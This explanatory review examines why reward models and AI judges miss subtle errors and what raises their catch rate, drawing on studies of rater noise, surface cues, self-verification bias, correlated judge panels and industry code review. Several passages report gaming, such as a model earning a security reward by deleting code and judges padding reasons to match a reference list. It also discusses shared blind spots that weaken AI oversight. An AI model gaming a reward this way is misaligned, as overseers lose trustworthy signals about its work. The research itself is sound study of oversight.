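*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences. If a reward model fits its data perfectly, the gap between its scores for a correct answer and a flawed one therefore equals the log-odds of raters choosing the correct one. That gap depends on how many raters noticed the error, however serious the error is.

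| Raters who prefer the correct answer | Its learned lead | Its lead if the faulty answer has a style bonus of 0.30 | Ratings needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.30 | No number is enough |
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.10 | About 270 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 9 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.64 | 1 |

A reward model would learn a modest style bonus of 0.30 from raters who choose the better-formatted of two equally correct answers 57% of the time. If only 55% of raters prefer the correct answer over the one with the error, that bonus is enough to put the faulty answer ahead when it is better formatted. The one-word error in RM-Bench fits this pattern, since it lowered the score by only 0.01 points and a few extra words raised it by more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found biases related to length, overconfidence and the style of particular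 language models even in five high-quality reward models.

Random noise in ratings shrinks the correct answer's lead but doesn't reverse it. With enough ratings, a reward model would rank the correct answer first even if only 51% of raters preferred it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this kind of noise by drawing 300,000 labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. The scaling trend was the same as in the noiseless experiments, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that more comparisons would average the noise out. However, the experiment didn't simulate raters' preferences for formatting.

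Real raters' mistakes may follow a pattern. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a rater's choice as

default + attention × true difference in quality

The grader's default includes habits such as a preference for familiar formats. A quality difference of 4 with attention of 0.05 gives the same log-odds, 0.20, as a difference of 0.2 with full attention of 1. Because the labels look the same, the reward model can't distinguish a serious hidden error from a trivial visible one. Halving the attention quadruples the number of labels needed to learn which answer is better, and with no attention, no number of labels is enough.

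Xing also shows that a reward model can get the ranking wrong even when a majority of raters picks the better answer in every pair. Suppose answer A is correct, B has a small error and C has a serious one, and 100 people vote on each pair. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, while B beats C by 75 to 25, perhaps because B and C have the same layout, which makes C's error easier to spot. A wins 110 votes in total and B wins 120. When every pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total, so it puts B first.

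Public votes on chatbots contain more circular patterns than chance would produce, and no single score can represent these patterns. But the votes compare whole language models, and voters with different tastes could produce the same patterns. The contractors who rated critiques for OpenAI provide more direct support, since they disagreed much more when they had no known bug to look for.

### Training pairs that differ in too many ways

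Preference data usually pair two separately written answers, which differ in length, layout and wording as well as in correctness. If length, layout or wording predicts which answer raters chose, a reward model can lower its loss without checking the facts. If this explanation is right, scores should shift when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of answers from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer ranks higher. In the benchmark's maths pairs, the correct answer always gave the result in a box and the wrong answer always gave it under a heading, so a model could pick the correct answer by its format alone. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Of the seven reward models that output a plain score, the most accurate one on the original pairs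 lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On the harder chat pairs, alterations then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 points, down from 16.6, but accuracy on the unaltered pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Their benchmark tests only whether a model ignores changes that don't matter, so a model could pass it and still miss one that does, such as a wrong dose.

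*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten kinds of change affect a reward model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the better answer. Five added noise to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five changed the style or language of the answers. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 reward models, and translating the answers significantly lowered that of 22.

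The same changes had little effect on maths and code. Zang and colleagues take this as robustness in objective subjects, but many reward models barely beat guessing on RM-Bench's code pairs. If a model's confidence is already low, the changes can't reduce it much, so a small effect doesn't show that the model understands the code.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for the cause inside four reward models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o kept rewording the parts of each answer that most affected the score until the reward model changed its preference. For one Skywork model, a classifier using these features could tell reworded pairs from the originals 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% using the raw activity. The study attributes the changed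 preferences to features that predict what people prefer but also change with the wording.

Those features explain only part of the problem. Suppressing the features that the rewording activated most strongly restored the correct preference in 29.5% of the reworded pairs, but also reversed the correct preference in 14.2% of the unaltered pairs. The experiment also can't show how often ordinary rewording changes a preference, because the search continued until it found a rewording that did.

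All three studies show that reward models respond to surface cues, but not that these cues make the models overlook errors. The *Themis* experiment is better evidence that they do, because adding training pairs that isolate a security fix made a reward model much better at judging security. The added pairs also covered more kinds of code problem, so the gain may not come entirely from how closely the two versions in each pair matched.

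### Is one wrong character too sharp a change?

Mathematicians can describe almost any curve as a sum of slow waves, which give its broad shape, and fast waves, which give its sharp corners and jumps. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) found that neural networks learn the slow waves first, a tendency it named spectral bias.

A one-character error is a sharp jump in quality. The sums over `range(1, n + 1)` and `range(1, n)` look almost the same to a network, but one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a reward model's score can change by at most L points for each unit of distance between two inputs. Then

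|score of the correct version − score of the faulty version| ≤ L × distance between them

If the grader's Lipschitz constant L is 0.5 and an edit moves the input by 0.1, the scores before and after the edit can differ by at most 0.05, even if the edit introduces a fatal error. To learn a larger gap, the grader needs a steeper function, which spectral bias would delay. If this explanation is right, the drop in score should depend on the size of the edit as well as the seriousness of the error, and longer training should help the grader catch small errors.

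Text consists of separate symbols, so researchers often study sensitivity instead of waves. Sensitivity is, roughly, the number of places where a change to the input alters the output, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes it as a counterpart of smoothness. The extreme case is computing parity, which means determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, because changing any digit changes the answer. Parity is hard for transformers, the networks behind language models. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) generated 10 million random transformers for strings of five digits, and none of them computed parity. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that when inputs are long and a transformer computes a highly sensitive function, small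 changes to its parameters usually make the function much less sensitive.

Flipping any one bit of an input changes its parity, but correctness isn't always this sensitive. Changing almost any operator in a working program breaks it, while a broken program usually stays broken after one more change. The proof in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) that random transformers fail on long inputs applies to functions that are sensitive to small changes on every input, so it doesn't cover correctness. Reward models also start from trained language models, not random ones, and the trained models may already represent two similar programs quite differently.

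Other networks do learn sharp boundaries. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) found that more accurate image classifiers change their output faster between classes and more slowly within each class. Reward models can also react strongly to single words, though not always for good reasons. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), reward models scored single words as answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, and words with positive associations scored higher. Some reward models correctly rank almost all hand-planted bugs in short functions but do badly on larger or less familiar changes, which is hard to explain by the size of the edit.

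For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected wrong answers that models gave naturally and wrong answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models did worse on the natural ones. The instructions may have left traces in the answers, but asking for subtle mistakes evidently didn't make them harder to detect.

#### The closest thing to a direct test

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to testing the smoothness explanation in reward models. The researchers collected five answers to each prompt and grouped the prompts by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into another. They then compared the score gaps of three graders:

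- A generative reward model without known correct answers gave larger gaps to answers that differed more, and almost none to very similar ones.
- The same kind of model with known correct answers gave larger gaps to similar answers.
- Automatic verifiers, such as unit tests for code, gave the largest gaps of all to similar answers.

Smoothness would explain the first result, but the graders worked on different tasks. Those with correct answers or verifiers marked subjects such as maths, logic and code, while the one without them marked subjects such as creative writing. Two similar stories are usually about equally good, so a small gap between their scores may be right. The second result also suggests that a reference answer can remove the problem. If so, the network was already able to represent the difference.

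A proper test would insert equally serious errors of different lengths into the same answers and check whether the shorter ones lower the score less. No such test of reward models appears to exist, so the smoothness explanation remains a hypothesis. If the effect is real, some training methods may make it worse. The method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises differences between a reward model's scores at neighbouring words in an answer. This reduces noise but, according to the paper, may make scores less accurate at words that carry a lot of information, which would include a wrong digit or unit.

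### Evidence the grader never sees

A grader can't detect an error that doesn't change what it sees. This is the best-supported explanation, because researchers have tested it by changing only what the grader sees. Ghafouri's medical graders, for example, did no better than chance when they saw only the task and the final answer, but beat chance when they saw more.

Showing AI reviewers the original request may not help them find errors, even though it should help them notice missing features. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI reviewers look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and showed only some of them the request. Without it, two Gemini models' F1 scores were 2.2 and 3.0 points higher, and GPT-5.4's was 0.2 points lower. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that the request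 made no clear difference.

AI graders can also miss errors when they have the necessary information. Judges with the full medical record still missed about half of the misreported values, and the models in *VIBEPASS* often couldn't prove a bug in a program they could read in full, even when they knew it was there.

### Errors without a penalty, and wrong diagnoses

Sometimes the grader finds the error but doesn't change its verdict. When GPT-4-Turbo's verdict missed an error in the 2024 checklist study, its explanation seldom mentioned the error, though it did so more often in reasoning tasks. This is therefore not the main cause of misses, and it matters mostly where the grader can check the answer by working through it. A reward model can't contradict itself this way, but it can fail similarly by lowering the score too little to change the ranking.

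In other cases the grader looks in the right place but reports the wrong fault, as in most of the misses in SecPRBench. This may be because training often rewards only the final choice. Suppose a grader compares the same two programs eight times and picks the better one each time, but cites the actual bug in only one evaluation and the layout in the other seven. A reward based on the choice alone gives all eight evaluations the same score, so training can't favour the one with the right reason.

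In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed this reward. Their judge first lists the differences between two answers and labels each as material or not. It earns a reward only if it chooses the right answer, and the size of the reward depends on how well its reasons match a reference list of material differences. They had to guard against the judge cheating by making one vague claim that fits several items on the list, or by listing dozens of differences so that some match.

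*RightDiff*'s eight-billion-parameter judge scored 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat pairs, the highest in its comparison. That fits the idea that judges benefit from learning which differences matter. But it scored 63.2% on code, behind another judge of the same size at 66.6%, so naming differences isn't enough for a judge to tell which program works. The other judges were trained on different data, and the comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores far higher on RM-Bench.

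### Mistakes that the writer and the grader share

A model that writes a bug because it misunderstands something may misunderstand it again when grading. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, including some of their own, without knowing who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. With that increase in odds, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

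In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems, mostly in maths, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much accuracy improves when a system keeps only the answers that a verifier accepts. For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right, a verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones keeps 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of what it keeps is right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 69%.

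Models benefited least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why reasoning models may gain little from checking themselves, which is that they check their work while writing and have already removed the errors they can find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

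Self-review can still work well. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models review and correct solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

The figures are the share of solutions that passed their tests. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired 21 failed ones and broke six working ones, so it could detect many of its own errors. When it reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. A different reviewer therefore doesn't help if it is much weaker or too ready to rewrite working code.

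In Song's experiment, two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another model caught 56.7%. The combination wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment measured what two reviewers both miss, not whether a model overlooks mistakes it made itself.

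### Which causes would a stronger grader still have?

| Cause | Reward models that only give a score | Judges that reason first | A much stronger grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters overlook the error | Applies directly | Applies if they train on such ratings | Remains unless the labels improve |
| Training pairs differ in too many ways | Applies strongly | Applies when only the verdict earns a reward | Should fade with closer pairs |
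| The score function is too smooth | Untested | Less likely | Would probably fade |
| Missing evidence | Applies | Applies | Remains |
| Error noticed but not penalised | Appears as a tiny score gap | Applies | Depends on the scoring rules |
| Wrong diagnosis | Doesn't apply, because they give no diagnosis | Applies | Should become rarer |
| Blind spots shared with the writer | Little direct evidence | Applies | May grow |

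Reasoning helps with smoothness because it can turn a small difference in the text into a large one. A judge that works through the faulty sales function writes down 5 where the answer should be 8, and it can compare those numbers more easily than two nearly identical loops. Even a more capable judge gains nothing from reasoning about a laboratory value that it can't look up.

Making a reward model more capable also doesn't correct the errors in its training labels. If 55% of raters prefer the correct answer, the reward lead that best fits their labels is 0.20, whatever the model's size, and a larger model may just learn the raters' preference for formatting more precisely. Developers can avoid this by taking labels from tests or from people who know where the error is, but only for errors that those tests or people can identify.

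Graders may also miss errors because they share the writer's blind spots, though this is the least certain explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. A stronger grader would make fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them could be mistakes that an equally strong writer also makes.

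## What raises the catch rate, and at what cost?

Rule-based checkers and well-chosen tests expose errors that AI graders miss when they only read an answer, but both work only for errors that somebody anticipated. Training on closely matched answers also helps, although the best results come when the test data resembles the training data. Adding judges helps little because they tend to miss the same errors. OpenAI and Anthropic let their code reviewers hold back doubtful findings, which spares programmers false alarms but leaves some bugs unreported.

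### Hints from a rule-based checker

Models often recognise an omission once somebody names it. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) automated this step at IBM for programs in COBOL, an old language still common in business software. A language model wrote 100 programs with realistic errors, experts confirmed the errors, and two of IBM's production judges graded the programs. The experts sorted the errors that the judges missed into six categories, such as calls with missing parameters and files that a program uses without checking that they opened.

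The team then wrote a checker that searches a program's text for more than 30 known problems. It produces a short message for each one it finds, and the messages go into the judge's prompt. The judge needs no retraining.

In the paper's revised version, four production judges found 45% to 63% of the errors in 100 new programs alone and 48% to 74% with the hints. The original version reported 45% to 53% alone and up to 94% with hints. The 94% came from gpt-oss-120b and is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that this judge, when given hints, repeated only 67% of the issues it had found without them. If it had found about half of all the errors alone, missing a third of those with hints would limit it to about 84%.

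All these figures are uncertain, because nobody knew how many errors the programs contained. Fandina and colleagues took the total to be everything that either the checker or the unaided judge reported. Errors that both missed therefore don't count against the judge, and a judge that repeats a false alarm from the checker is credited with finding an error. The test also had no correct programs, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

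The main drawback of hints is that they draw the judges' attention away from other problems. With hints, the four judges repeated only 45% to 70% of the findings they had made without them. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs, which the experiment couldn't measure because it didn't include a second run without hints. Running the judge both with and without hints and merging the findings would avoid the loss, but it would double the cost and keep the false alarms from both runs.

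A checker that searches for patterns can't catch errors that depend on what the program is for. It can flag `verify=False` or a file operation without a status check, but not the faulty `len(sales) - 1` in the sales function, because the same expression is correct in a loop that compares each day with the next. It can flag a refund period of 60 days that should be 30 only if somebody writes that rule for that program. In Ghafouri's medical study, fixed rules caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong codes.

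IBM has also used the combination in a product. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assesses translated programs with both checkers and LLM judges.

### Running the code

A judge that reads the sales function has to think of an input whose best window comes last, but a computer can try many random inputs. With one-day windows and lists of ten different numbers, one random list in ten exposes the bug, so trying ten lists exposes it 65% of the time and trying fifty exposes it 99.5% of the time.

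The tester also needs to know the right answer for each list. A slower but simpler version of the function can supply it:

```python
def slow_best_window(sales, k):
    return max(sum(sales[i:i + k])
               for i in range(len(sales) - k + 1))
```

This version adds up every window from scratch, so it has no running total to get wrong. The comparison misses the error if both versions share the same misunderstanding, for example if both add up any seven days in a row when the task meant calendar weeks.

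Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. It works well for memory errors because nobody has to specify the correct output for each input. A memory-checking tool stops the program as soon as it reads past the end of its data. Fuzzing is much worse at finding a missing permission check, because the program returns another user's data without crashing or reporting an error.

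Type and unit checkers find some errors without running the code. If a program stores milligrams and milliequivalents as different types, the checker rejects code that mixes them up, but it still accepts a tenfold overdose in the right unit.

| Error | A check that exposes it | A check that lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Loop stops one day early | Random lists, compared with the simple version | A list whose best window comes first |
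| `verify=False` | A server with a forged certificate, which the program must refuse | Fetching a legitimate page |
| Path check without the slash | A request for `/safedir-private/keys.txt` | A request for `/etc/passwd` |
| 40 mg instead of 40 mEq | Separate types for the two units | A rule that doses must be positive |
| Dose ten times too high | A maximum dose for each drug | Separate types for the two units |

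Every check in the middle column catches an error only if somebody has already thought of it, and ordinary tests often miss errors. In Dong's study of an AI auditor, nearly two thirds of the faulty programs passed the visible tests. The typical faulty program in *VIBEPASS* passes 71% of the official tests, so it would pass five randomly chosen tests about 18% of the time.

Language models can write more tests, but Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) note in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* that models working alone often write tests that don't compile or that run too little of the code. Even a test that runs every line can miss a bug. For example, a test with sales of 5, 1, 3 and 2 and a two-day window runs every line of the faulty function, but the function still returns the correct result.

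Training needs far more tests. *Aletheia* (2026) points out that self-contained programs with tests are scarce even in collections of contest problems, and that automatic test writers struggle to specify the right result for open-ended tasks. It therefore studies models that judge code without running it, which brings back the problem of graders missing subtle bugs.

Trębacz and colleagues compared a GPT-5 reviewer that saw only the diff with one that could also read the whole project and run programs. The second reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, whereas most other remedies improve one of these and worsen the other. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from reading the rest of the project.

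### Training on closely matched answers

OpenAI's critics improved after training on inserted bugs, as did the *Themis* reward models after training on real security fixes. Newer methods also teach the grader where the important difference is.

RightDiff, the judge that lists differences before it chooses, earns this reward in training:

reward = (1 if the choice is right, otherwise 0) × share of the reference differences it found

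If the reference list has four important differences, a judge that picks the right answer and finds two of them earns 0.5. A judge that picks the wrong answer earns nothing, even if it finds all four. Partial matches earn partial credit. Chen and colleagues tested removing the second factor, starting from a judge that had learned only by imitating examples.

| Training | Accuracy on RM-Bench | Right choice without the right evidence |
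|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewards for the right choice | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewards for the right choice and differences | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the choice made the judge less accurate and nearly doubled the cases in which it was right for the wrong reason. The last column makes RightDiff look slightly better than it is, because the training rewarded agreement with the same kind of reference list. The gain in accuracy doesn't have that problem, but it is modest, and the judge has to write out differences, criteria and evaluations before each verdict, whereas an ordinary reward model only computes a number.

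#### A security score for each block of code

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to score a program block by block. In the vulnerable version of each function, they labelled the blocks that the repair had changed as vulnerable, and they labelled all the code in the repaired version as secure. The model thus learned from the few lines that made a function vulnerable instead of from a single label for the whole function.

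Each block's score r is the model's probability that the block is safe minus its probability that it is vulnerable. An ordinary average would hide one bad block among many good ones, so the overall score is a weighted average, with weights proportional to e^(−r/τ) so that riskier blocks count more. Suppose nine blocks score 0.9 and one scores −0.8. The ordinary average is 0.73, which looks safe, but the weighted average with τ = 0.5 is −0.41.

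SecCodePRM classified both versions correctly in 93.7% of PrimeVul pairs and called both safe in the rest. The general models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study classified at most 18% of similar pairs correctly. But SecCodePRM's accuracy fell from 97% on PrimeVul to 72% on SVEN, a smaller, human-labelled set. On PreciseBugs, which contains very long programs, 53% of its warnings were correct and it caught 67% of the vulnerable examples.

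Since a fifth of the PreciseBugs examples were vulnerable, the figures imply that SecCodePRM wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. At that rate, if only 1% of programs were vulnerable, about 4% of the warnings would be real. SecCodePRM also got a perfect score on incomplete programs from PreciseBugs, which is odd given its results on complete ones and suggests that the incomplete programs contain a shortcut to the right answer. The 93.7% is therefore poor evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar code.

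SecCodePRM can also help another model produce safer code by ranking its drafts. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, choosing drafts this way raised the share of programs that were both working and safe by 13 percentage points. The other model has to write up to 20 drafts for each one that the programmer sees.

#### A noisy grader that still trains safer code

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, used a security grader as a training reward. The grader in their system, SecCoderX, is an eight-billion-parameter reward model that reasons before giving a verdict. They chose it over conventional code analysers, which cover a fixed list of weaknesses, run slowly and often need a program that compiles. Each training task is designed to elicit a particular weakness, such as SQL injection,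 and SecCoderX specifies which one the grader should look for.

On average across four benchmarks, the grader caught 81.2% of vulnerable code when told the type of weakness, and 59.4% of its warnings were right. Without that information, which an ordinary reviewer doesn't have, it caught 78.8%, and 54.0% of its warnings were right. On PrimeVul, only 50.3% of its warnings were right. If half the functions in that test were vulnerable, the grader flagged about 80% of both the vulnerable and the safe ones, so it could hardly tell them apart.

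Even so, training with this grader made models write safer code. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of safe programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the score for working code fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. An earlier method, ProSec, raised the share of safe programs to 48.3% but cut the score for working code to 37.2%. Training can average out the grader's random mistakes, which a programmer reading one warning at a time can't do, but it can't correct for a type of flaw that the grader always accepts.

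Wu and colleagues had to stop the model from earning the reward by deleting code, since an empty program has no security flaws. They penalised answers much shorter than the model's original answer and rewarded those with a similar structure. Tests would have shown more directly whether the code worked, but writing thorough ones for 24,000 varied tasks was too expensive.

### More attempts and more judges

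A grader that reads the same code several times finds more errors but also raises more false alarms, as Dong's auditor did when it read each program eight times.

In OpenAI's data, by contrast, longer reasoning mainly reduced false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known severe issues even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. When they cut the computing budget, however, the catch rate fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

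The effect of using several judges depends on how a system combines their verdicts and how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose each of three judges catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers.

| Rule | Catch rate if mistakes are independent | False alarms if mistakes are independent | Both rates if the judges always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn if any judge objects | 94% | 27% | 60% and 10% |
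| Warn if at least two object | 65% | 3% | 60% and 10% |

Majority voting lowers the catch rate for errors that most judges miss, as in Ghafouri's study. If each judge catches 40% of these errors, a majority of three independent judges catches 35%.

#### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians can express overlap as an effective number of judges. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the effective number is

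n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges join a panel, it can't be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent judges and limits a panel of any size to about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

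*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers, using 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
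| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven of these models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges' errors overlap the most, even though the judges come from different companies. If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Adding weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but the panel was less accurate than the top three models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the top models did worse and the mixed panel was the most accurate.

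Neither study tested small errors specifically, so these correlations may not hold exactly for them. SecPRBench reports a similar result for security flaws, with three of its reviewers together finding nearly everything that all eight did.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic set the balance

Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks all of the company's internal pull requests. They tuned it to raise few false alarms because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Users can change how much it reports, with instructions that range from reporting only problems that are certain and critical to sharing as many findings as possible.

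OpenAI's training checks are deliberately more sensitive than a reviewer of everyday code, and they can use information about the task that such a reviewer doesn't have. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one grader for both training and everyday review. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive reviewer might write overly cautious code that frustrates users.

Anthropic's agents also try to confirm their findings before programmers see them. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, teams can require stronger evidence, such as the exact file and line behind a claim. In the version that programmers run themselves, the low and medium effort settings report only the most certain findings, while higher settings cover more and include less certain ones.

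AI reviewers may catch more problems if they report broadly and weak findings are removed afterwards. CodeRabbit, which sells its own AI reviewer, suggests this approach after finding that Claude Opus 4.8 reported fewer critical problems than its existing setup, 29 compared with 35. The company's working explanation is that the model follows instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" too literally.

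The choice of model also affects how many issues are caught and how many comments are useful. In another CodeRabbit test, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Claude Opus 5 made the cleanest comments but had the lowest coverage of any Opus setup the company had tested. As a vendor, CodeRabbit has an interest in showing that models need its filtering.

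Thorough review is also slow and expensive. Anthropic put the average at about 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per pull request. At that rate, a company with 100 pull requests would pay $1,500 to $2,500 a day, and more if it also reviewed every update to them. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this would be practical for busy teams. Anthropic saves money by giving trivial changes a lighter check. This is somewhat risky because a serious error can be a single line, although the system caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication.

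### Do people still need to read the code?

In June 2026, Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argued that coding agents have made routine human review unnecessary. His case has three parts:

1. Agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team.
2. Having people check code written by AI gives false reassurance. The code looks plausible, the tests pass, and reviewers under time pressure approve it. The queue also grows as agents write faster.
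3. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, while the bugs that only a person would catch are becoming fewer.

He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must be accountable. An independent agent would review everything else and refer uncertain cases to a person.

OpenAI's critic experiment supports the second argument, since paid reviewers caught fewer inserted bugs than the models did. The evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, which measures whether agents can fix reported problems, but in *VIBEPASS*, skill at solving problems didn't reliably predict skill at proving that a program was wrong. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as instantaneous, but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average.

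The main objection is that a writer and a reviewer built on similar models may share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws and proposes specialised security models. For missed defects in general, he recommends several independent agents that must all approve a change before it goes in. Extra agents help less when they tend to miss the same flaws. If two reviewers each miss 25% of flaws, the share missed by both is 6% when their misses are independent, but 17% at the correlation of 0.56 measured among the leading judges in the panel studies. Requiring every agent to approve also lets one agent's false alarm block a change.

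OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model, so its data are directly relevant to this dispute. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and see no sign that oversight has weakened much. But the reviewer doesn't comment on errors that both it and the writer miss, so the share of comments that lead to a change can't reveal them. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

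The most useful evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' collection of real bugs. The best AI reviewer caught 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so human review alone leaves many bugs that AI can find. But the AI also missed about 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and without human review those would have got through unless tests or another check stopped them. The benchmark doesn't show how many of these missed bugs were serious, or whether people who now review far more code, much of it written by AI, would still catch them.
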